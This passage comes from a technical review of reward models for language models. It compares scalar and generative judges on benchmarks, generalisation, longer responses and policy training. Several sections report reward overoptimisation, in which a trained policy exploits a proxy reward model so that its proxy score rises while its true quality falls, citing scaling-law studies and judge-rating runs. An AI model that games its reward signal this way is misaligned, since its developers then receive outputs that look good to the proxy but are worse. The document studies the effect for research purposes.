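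The screenwriters' training labels did not include reasons, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair, with the pair presented in both orders. They kept about 1,400 analyses in which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, and trained the judge to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining labelled pairs and on pairs where several language models agreed in both orders.

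| Size of Qwen2.5 base model | Bradley–Terry (%) | Generative, imitation only (%) | Generative, with reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| 14 billion | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| 32 billion | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

The trained 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with the screenwriters more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0% of test pairs) and Claude Sonnet 4 (62.0%), which were only prompted. Reinforcement learning added about 5 to 6 points at every model size. This supports the suspicion that LitBench's reasoning model performed worse because it learned only by imitation.

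The comparison with Bradley–Terry is harder to interpret. The three scalar models used the same base models as the generative ones, which strengthens the comparison, but it isn't clear that they used the same labels. The main text describes human labels from screenwriters. An appendix first describes the training data for both kinds of model as machine annotations, then as a mixture of human and machine judgements. If the scalar models were trained only on machine labels, the 14-point gap partly reflects the value of the screenwriters' labels.

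Machine labels would not fully explain the result. Labels from the language models used match screenwriters' preferences about 60% of the time, so a scalar model that had learned the labels well should have scored closer to 60% than to 54%. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. LitBench's scalar models had 43,827 story pairs, and a generative judge needs fewer because it can already assess a plot sensibly before any training. The task also suits written analysis, because checking whether a continuation follows its outline and keeps its characters consistent is closer to checking facts than to judging style.

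### How far the differences explain the results

| | WritingPreferenceBench | RMGAP, writing | LitBench | Storytelling judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Trained annotators | Language models, which wrote prompts to fit responses | Reddit upvotes | Professional screenwriters |
| Generative models | Trained, but not on creative writing | Only prompted | Trained on the same pairs as the scalar models | Trained on story pairs |
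| Scalar models had seen similar data | No | Partly, through general preference data | Yes | Unclear |
| Scalar accuracy (%) | 52.3, average in English | 67.7, best | 78 | 54.1 |
| Generative accuracy (%) | 67.0, average in English | 62.4 for the 7B verifier, 65.6 for the best | 78, or 72 with reasoning | 68.3 |

Differences in training explain much of the pattern. RMGAP compares trained scalar models with prompted generative ones, and the best scalar model scores highest. On LitBench, both families learned from the same pairs, and they tie. The storytelling judge had screenwriters' labels that its scalar rivals may have lacked, and it clearly outperforms them. On LitBench, training on relevant stories added 18 to 20 points to small models, which is more than the average gap between families in any of the four studies.

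The source of the labels could also explain the results, since generative models lead in both studies with expert labels and in neither of the other two. Experts who score texts against written criteria may prefer qualities that a critique can describe, whereas a Reddit reader may vote for a joke without thinking about why it works. But the studies with expert labels are also the ones in which the scalar models had no relevant training or it is unclear whether they had any, so these four studies can't separate the two explanations.

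It is still unclear whether reasoning helps. Only LitBench compares the same kind of generative model with and without reasoning, and it found that reasoning made the model perform worse. WritingPreferenceBench and the storytelling study include no generative model trained to give a verdict without reasoning, so their results can't show whether reasoning helped. An experiment could settle this by training a scalar model, a verdict-only model and a reasoning model on the same expert-labelled pairs, using reinforcement learning for the reasoning model.

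One version of RM-R1 scored 81.8% in one study and 59.8% in another on the same benchmark, which differences in design also can't explain. This 22-point gap is larger than either family's average lead in these four studies, and only a rerun with published outputs would resolve it.

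## Generalisation beyond the training data

LitBench's Bradley–Terry model predicted Reddit upvotes well, but it agreed with readers much less often on stories written by language models. Accuracy on familiar data can therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on other data.

A reward model may have to judge responses that cover a new topic, reword familiar content, or are much longer than its training examples. The form of the judgement can also change, as when a model trained to choose between two responses has to score a single response. The evidence for generative reward models' reputation for generalising better comes mainly from changes of topic. Scalar models do at least as well on longer responses, and they avoid the problems that generative models have when the form of the judgement changes.

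### A change of topic

Mahan and colleagues reported in 2024 that their generative models beat Bradley–Terry models by 10–45% on out-of-distribution tasks. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so differences between base models can't explain the result. The researchers trained one set of models on UltraFeedback's general instructions and another on UltraInteract's reasoning problems, then tested both sets on RewardBench.

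Most of the models trained on UltraFeedback scored about 73–74% on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench, STaR-DPO, which writes its reasoning before its verdict, scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for GenRM, which gives only a verdict. The Bradley–Terry model and PairRM scored lower still. The main difference was in the Safety group, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. In the other three groups, GenRM was about as accurate as STaR-DPO.

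The gaps were much larger after training on UltraInteract, even though the scalar models scored slightly higher on held-out pairs. On RewardBench's Reasoning group, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, GenRM 70.8% and the Bradley–Terry model below 50%. The upper end of the 10–45% range almost certainly comes from this experiment.

The Bradley–Terry model's below-chance score is surprising because UltraInteract and RewardBench's Reasoning group both contain maths and code. The score means that some features of good responses in UltraInteract were more common in RewardBench's bad responses than in its good ones. Those features probably related more to how the solutions were written than to their topic.

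Part of STaR-DPO's advantage also comes from extra computation, since its scores are majority votes over 32 samples. The 81.9% matches its score after the second of three rounds of training on UltraFeedback. With a single sample, that version scored 78.5%, slightly below GenRM. GenRM gains little from voting because the probabilities of its two verdict letters already show which letter would win the vote. After training on UltraInteract, voting added about 5 points to STaR-DPO's overall RewardBench score, far too little to explain the gap in Reasoning.

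### What the base model already knew

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a fairly good judge before this training. Mahan and colleagues give its RewardBench score, when it reasoned first and voted over 32 samples, as 77.8% in one passage and 75.2% in another. They put the gain from their training at only 2–6% on out-of-distribution tasks. Much of the generative models' advantage over Bradley–Terry models was therefore already present in the base model.

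The results by group support this. On the Reasoning group, the untrained judge scored 76.6%, higher than both GenRM and the Bradley–Terry model scored after they were trained on UltraInteract. On the other groups the judge scored 78.0%, and training it with STaR-DPO on UltraInteract lowered that to 75.0%. A judge can use what the base model learned about following instructions, and its prompt lists the qualities to look for. A new reward head must learn what makes a response good from the preference pairs alone, so it may learn something much narrower.

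A generative model can also lose this advantage through training, as did the judges trained on justifications of a known answer. The table compares them with STaR-DPO after the first and third rounds of training. All scores are percentages and use 32 votes.

| Judge and round | UltraFeedback, held-out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held-out | RewardBench after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
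| STaR-DPO, first | 71.3 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| STaR-DPO, third | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |
| Justifications, first | 73.1 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| Justifications, third | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

Both methods produce judges that write out their reasoning, but after training on UltraInteract, the judges' RewardBench scores differ by 21 points. Clearly, how a judge is trained to reason matters more here than whether it reasons.

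Mahan and colleagues' explanation, that the justifications were too unlike the model's own writing, doesn't fit well with another of their experiments. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model for one round on reasoning from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, then for two rounds on its own reasoning. Its RewardBench score was 77.1% after the first round, then fell to 68.8% and 63.4%. When the first round used GPT-4's reasoning instead, the score rose from 69.6% to 78.3% over the two later rounds. Each version was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

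### Maths data in a broad training set

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing one topic from a varied training set. They retrained DeepSeek-GRM without any data from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, all data | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| 27B, no MATH data | 96.1 | 70.4 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
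| 16B, all data | 90.8 | 74.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| 16B, no MATH data | 95.0 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 74.3 |

Although the Reasoning group is mostly maths, the larger model lost only 1.3 points there, while the smaller model lost 7.5. Both lost more on Chat Hard (7.9 and 10.9 points) but improved on ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model can generalise beyond the domains in its training data.

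The results show that maths examples can help a model judge difficult chat responses, perhaps because both tasks require it to find a specific fault in a plausible response. They are weaker evidence that the model can judge an unfamiliar topic, since its remaining data included large general collections that probably contained some maths. Removing MATH may also have removed every example in which DeepSeek-GRM had to mark a single response as correct or incorrect, since those examples all came from problems with checkable answers.

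Liu and colleagues didn't retrain any of their scalar models without the MATH data. Their matched comparison of five designs therefore can't show whether the generative model depends less than the scalar models on having seen a topic in training.

### Rewards without a reward head

Researchers can test a change of wording more cleanly than a change of topic, because they can rewrite a response and keep its meaning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used this approach to compare a reward head with an implicit reward model, which takes its score from a language model's own probabilities:

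r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives the whole response, and π_ref(y | x) is that probability before training. If training doubles a response's probability and β is 1, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Any language model trained with DPO can serve as an implicit reward model. It returns a number and no critique, so it counts as scalar, although it has no reward head.

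Explicit and implicit reward models can use the same base model, preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit models were usually less accurate, especially on new data. To explain this, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a response outside the training set. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden states fixed, so that training changes only the last layer.

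With a reward head, the change is

change in score = η · g · h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and g is one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled choice. The new response's score rises if its hidden state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. The particular words matter only through the hidden states.

In the example from the section on scalar models, the chosen response had the hidden state (0.5, 2, −1), the rejected one had (0.5, 0.5, −0.25), and g was 0.23. Suppose a paraphrase of the chosen response has the hidden state (0.4, 1.8, −0.9). The dot product of this state with the difference between the chosen and rejected states is about 3.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the original pair therefore raises the paraphrase's score by 0.1 × 0.23 × 3.4 ≈ 0.08, even though the paraphrase isn't in the training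 data.

### Why an implicit reward depends on exact words

The update for an implicit model compares every token in the new response with every token in the two training responses. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens by a coefficient:

ρ = M − P(new token | training context) − P(training token | new context) + A

M is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 if they aren't. A is the chance that the model would sample the same token in both contexts. Comparisons with the chosen response add to the new response's reward, and those with the rejected response subtract from it.

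Suppose the responses are single words, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.2, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1. The training pair prefers "yes" to "no". For the new response "sure", A is 0.34, so the comparison with "yes" gives 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.36, and the comparison with "no" gives 0 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.34 = −0.06. The update subtracts the second value from the first, which gives −0.30. Learning to prefer "yes" therefore lowers the reward for "sure", even though the two words mean the same here.

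The same calculation for "never" also gives −0.30. Razin and colleagues prove that if every response is one token long and the hidden states stay fixed, an implicit model always gives equal rewards to two tokens that were absent from its training responses. Such a tie counts as 50% accuracy. A model with a reward head can rank the two tokens correctly if the hidden states already separate good responses from bad ones.

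Real responses are longer, and training normally also changes the hidden states. Razin and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment training every layer. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses always agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes". One rejected response was "My judgement: no". The paraphrases included "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

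Models with a reward head ranked every original and paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit models also ranked every original pair correctly, but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs, far below the 50% predicted by the one-token theory. The wording may explain the difference, because both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", which began only rejected responses in training. If so, the result supports the theory, but also makes implicit models look worse than they would with more varied data.

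An implicit model can evidently learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. This counts against the competing explanation that implicit models have a harder task because raising a response's reward also makes the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Their implicit model recognised valid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the reward head, but couldn't write a single valid route.

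### Paraphrase, translation and new domains

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. To test changes of domain, they used maths and code from RewardBench and the RewardMATH maths set.

A third design bases its reward on the token probability of the word "Yes", without a written critique. The table gives average accuracy over the six base models.

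| Test | Reward head (%) | Probability of "Yes" (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

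In this experiment, models that use the probability of "Yes" as the reward generalise much like those with a reward head, although many papers call them generative. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts this. The word "Yes" is the same for every response, and the model processes the response before producing that word, so training again affects new responses mainly through their hidden states. The experiment doesn't show how written reasoning would change the result.

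Implicit models were the least accurate under every change of wording, which Razin and colleagues interpret as a lack of robustness, but they were also the least accurate on the original responses. Paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by 6.7 points, almost the same as the 6.5-point drop for the reward heads. Translation lowered it by only about 3 points, compared with 9 to 11 for the reward heads. The realistic test confirms that implicit models are less accurate on these responses, but it doesn't show that new wording generally lowers their accuracy more than that of reward heads.

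Razin and colleagues respond that the original test pairs also contain new wording. A held-out response never repeats a training response exactly, so dependence on particular words could lower accuracy even in-distribution. This is plausible, but it makes the initial gap and the effect of paraphrasing harder to separate than the small experiment suggests.

The ranking of the models changes on new domains. On RewardBench maths, the reward heads and the "Yes" models had accuracy close to chance, while the implicit models reached 73.7%. The implicit models also led on code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why, and they leave open whether implicit models have a consistent advantage on some kinds of new data.

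Training on RewardMATH produced the largest difference between designs in the study. On RewardBench maths, the reward heads scored 98.8%, the "Yes" models 91.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the shift from RewardMATH to RewardBench maths as a change of wording, although the two sets also come from different sources. None of the designs did well on other subjects, with average scores across general chat and code between 50.5% and 56.3%.

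Whether a scalar model generalises from one maths dataset to another depends heavily on the datasets. Mahan and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model, trained on one set of reasoning problems, scored below 50% on RewardBench's Reasoning group. Razin and colleagues' reward heads, trained with the same loss on another set, were almost perfect on the maths in that group.

In all these tests, the researchers rewrote the responses but not the prompts. When prompts were reworded on RMGAP, the best scalar model kept its ranking of the responses far more often than the large generative models did.

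### Longer responses

Most reward benchmarks contain responses of tens or hundreds of tokens, whereas in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) chosen responses average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741. Its tasks are question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and maths. A model picks the best of four responses, except in maths, where it compares two.

Language models labelled the responses for every task except maths, where the researchers checked the final answers. For the other tasks, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. The researchers then selected one response and three with lower scores, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the top-scoring response of the four to each of the others. High accuracy on the first four tasks therefore means agreement with two language models, and it may partly reflect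 a preference for longer responses.

The table shows some of the main results, with generative models choosing the best response directly.

| Model | Family | Overall (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 74.4 | 72.3 |
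| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9 | 73.1 |

A scalar model with 3 billion parameters leads much larger generative models by 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie. The generative models had no special training as judges, so the table is weak evidence of how well generative reward models would perform if trained on the same preference data.

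The benchmark paper concludes that generative models are better at judging reasoning because they can write out their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fits that conclusion, but the other generative models in the table scored between 73.1% and 80.1%, and none clearly beat the best scalar model's 78.7%. Written reasoning may be necessary to reach 90%, but it isn't sufficient.

On question answering, GPT-4o agreed with the labels only 46.5% of the time, even though its own ratings helped to produce them. For the labels, it scored each response against detailed criteria, whereas in the test it chose among four responses at once. The same model's judgements can evidently differ considerably depending on the procedure.

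### Training length and the position of errors

To test whether a reward model needs long training examples, the same researchers made 30,000 preference pairs and divided them into four groups by length. They trained scalar and generative models on each group and tested them on the benchmark. The scalar models were about equally accurate whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama.

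This is the most direct evidence that scalar models generalise better to longer responses, but it isn't conclusive, because long and short responses may also differ in topic or difficulty. The effect of the base model also suggests that other generative models could behave differently.

A second experiment tested how well reward models notice errors in long responses. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made two copies of each, inserting false or harmful statements into one and similar but correct or harmless statements at the same places in the other, so that the presence of insertions wouldn't reveal which copy was worse. They made 7,200 pairs, with about one insertion per 1,000 tokens.

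GPT-4o was less accurate on longer responses, even though they contained more errors. It also missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. Length affected an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model much less, but that model detected errors best when they were near the end.

The researchers suggest that the scalar model focuses on the end of a text because the two texts in a training pair share a prompt and differ only afterwards. The reward head could also contribute, since it uses only the final hidden state, which may retain more information about recent text. The experiment tested only one model from each family, so it can't show whether either pattern is typical. The models also differ in training, since GPT-4o is a general model that the researchers only prompted, while the Skywork model was trained on preferences.

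### Scoring instead of choosing

A generative model that can choose the best of several responses may still be bad at scoring them one at a time. *Long-form RewardBench* tests the same models on both tasks.

| Model | Choosing, overall (%) | Scoring, overall (%) | Choosing, maths (%) | Scoring, maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 53.1 | 78.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 40.8 | 90.2 | 64.9 |
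| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2 | 36.7 | 73.4 | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 29.2 | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 41.1 | 73.1 | 64.0 |

Every model loses at least 19 points overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash loses its lead in maths too, and falls well below the small scalar model's 78.7%.

Ties cause much of the lost accuracy. If a rejected response gets the same score as the chosen one, the benchmark counts the whole prompt as an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on only 9.3% of question-answering prompts when it scored responses, although guessing at random among the four responses would give 25%. Liu and colleagues break ties at random when they test DeepSeek-GRM, and that rule would have produced higher accuracy here.

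A scalar model's scores almost never tie, so it has an advantage whenever responses must be scored separately. The advantage is smaller in best-of-N sampling, where a generative model can choose a response directly.

Many specially trained judges learn only to compare two responses, and fail to produce a readable answer when the prompt asks for anything else. The table shows the share of unreadable outputs for three such judges on the four tasks other than maths.

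| Judge | Choosing, accuracy (%) | Choosing, unreadable (%) | Scoring, accuracy (%) | Scoring, unreadable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge, 32B | 51.6 | 23.3 | 37.1 | 46.7 |
| Selene-1-Mini, 8B | 57.3 | 7.9 | 25.6 | 71.2 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 25.1 | 68.8 | 24.3 | 73.9 |

The low accuracy of these judges is weak evidence of whether they can recognise a good long response. Skywork-Critic gave no usable answer for more than two-thirds of the prompts, even when it only had to choose a response. A developer could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by having the judges compare two responses at a time, as they were trained to do.

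More varied training seems to prevent the problem. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM on single responses, pairs and larger groups, and the model always gave each response its own score. On the best-of-N parts of RMB, they compared showing it all the responses at once with showing it the best response and one other at a time. On helpfulness, its accuracy was 62.3% with all the responses and 62.1% with pairs. On harmlessness, it was 57.0% with all the responses and 57.5% with pairs.

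The model also generalised to a different scale for rating single responses. In training it rated them only 0 or 1, but Liu and colleagues had it use a scale of 1 to 10 on ReaLMistake, which tests whether a model can find errors in single responses. With eight votes, it reached a ROC-AUC of 74.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's 74.3%.

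## From benchmark accuracy to training a policy

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. In training, the policy writes the responses, and each update makes it write more of whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, that kind becomes more common. An error that barely affects benchmark accuracy can therefore end up affecting most of the responses in training.

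This effect can be large under the training objective from the first section. The policy that maximises that objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses have a flaw for which the reward model wrongly gives 1 extra point, that all responses otherwise score the same, and that β is 0.2. The odds of a flawed response then rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and the flaw appears in about 60% of the trained policy's responses.

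### Overoptimisation with scalar models

Tracking this effect closely with human labels is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller scalar models, called proxies, were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the policy's score from the gold model changed.

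They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

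For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 responses per prompt. With more responses, the chosen one's proxy score would keep rising but its true quality would fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted results up to N = 60,000.

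Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Picking the highest-scoring response partly selects for errors that raise the score, but true quality still rises. If errors vary as much as true quality does, true quality rises by half as much as the score.

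Larger proxies and more labels delayed or reduced the fall, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

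*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, so overoptimisation isn't limited to reward heads.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

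σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the data can't support more than picking the best of about 2pM candidates. If pM is 1,000, the limit from the data is 3.9σ. If pM is a million, it is 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. Allowing a divergence much above log(pM) adds risk without adding any possible gain.

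In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and a related reweighting method, not reinforcement learning.

### Which benchmark scores predict training results

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict how people judge a policy trained with it. They took nine popular reward models, none of them a generative judge, and had each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring response became the chosen one and another became the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting dataset with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies through Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models.

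The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. Reward model size was a poor predictor of policy rating. A reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated policy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version.

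Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted them better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which is a practical reason to care about domain bias. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

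With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before naming the best. They also chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, which makes it harder for that benchmark to separate them. Each policy learned from a fixed dataset, so it couldn't keep finding new responses that its reward model overrated.

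Malik and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy keeps writing new responses during training. The reward models with the lowest RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Whether the reward model and the policy started from the same model mattered more. When they didn't, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. A developer may therefore get a better policy by training a less accurate reward model from the policy's own starting model than by using the top reward model on a public ranking.

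### Ties and coarse scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much they differ. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the variance of the rewards across the responses a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold.

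A reward model that scored good answers 0.501 and bad ones 0.500 would have perfect accuracy but could still train a policy more slowly than a less accurate model with wider gaps. The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical responses much better than another's. This is one possible explanation for Malik and colleagues' result, though they didn't test it.

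GRPO's normalisation partly corrects for small gaps between rewards, but it can't recover differences that rounding has removed. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out that a group of responses with identical rewards contributes no signal. If a generative judge critiques a group of eight competent responses and gives each a 7, those critiques therefore provide no training signal.

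Near-ties cause a different problem, because normalisation magnifies small differences in score. If seven responses get a 7 and one gets an 8, the normalised rewards are about −0.38 for each 7 and +2.65 for the 8. The policy then learns strongly from a one-point difference, even if that difference is only noise in the scoring.

As with CE-RM, a finer scale isn't always better. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a four-point scale with one from 0 to 10. The coarser scale raised the policy's average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 0.85 to 0.83. The paper suggests that small amounts of partial credit had been weakening the signal.

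### Turning verdicts into rewards

Pairwise judges don't produce a score that can be normalised, so developers have to construct one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 labelled pairs. The generative models ranked responses much more accurately on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the probability of the verdict token as the reward in GRPO.

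Their explanation is that after generating an argument for A, a judge gives the token "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly or far better. They replaced the probability with a count of wins. One version compares the policy's responses with one another, and the other compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a language model, for policies that reason before answering.

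| Reward used in training | 3B reward model (%) | 8B reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, wins against other responses | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors, 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 |

Counting wins added more than switching from a scalar to a generative model. But the comparison didn't include a scalar model with its scores converted into wins in the same way, so some of the gain may come from using ranks rather than from the generative judge. Also, only the generative models were trained on annotators' written reasons.

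Comparing all pairs among eight responses takes 28 judgements, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient option, but they save judgements only when there are few anchors or the group of responses is large.

### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran the largest comparison of generative judges as training signals. Some of their judges reason before giving a verdict, and others only give the verdict. The experiment has three layers, all built from Qwen3 models:

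1. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from 21,000 LitBench story pairs to predict Reddit upvotes. It gives only a verdict, and it agreed with the upvotes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. The gold judge relabelled about 21,800 pairs, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from those labels. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the verdicts, and the reasoning judges learned through GRPO.
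3. Each small judge trained a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, and the gold judge compared the results.

The policies were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two stories for each prompt, the small judge compares them in both orders, and DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred story. If the two verdicts cancel out, the system drops the pair. Two judges can therefore differ in which pairs they keep for training as well as in how they label them.

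The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but the policies they trained were usually worse. The table shows the difference between the two policies' peak Elo ratings during training. A 400-point Elo lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
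| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge won in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

Accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality within a single training run. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

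In one run, a policy overoptimised against its reasoning judge between steps 320 and 460, when the judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. Larger policies peaked sooner with a reasoning judge, at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

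Increasing the judge's size helped even when it was already larger than the policy. With answer-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with a judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Loosening the constraint on the policy by cutting DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002 also raised the peak gold rating, from under 400 to over 1,100, so the tighter settings had stopped the policy well before its peak.

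### How far the seven wins can be trusted

The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. Imitation and GRPO might produce different training signals even if both judges wrote the same kind of output, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also covers only creative writing, has one run per setting and includes no scalar model. The result doesn't show how a scalar model would have performed, even though an answer-only judge, like a scalar model, writes no critique.

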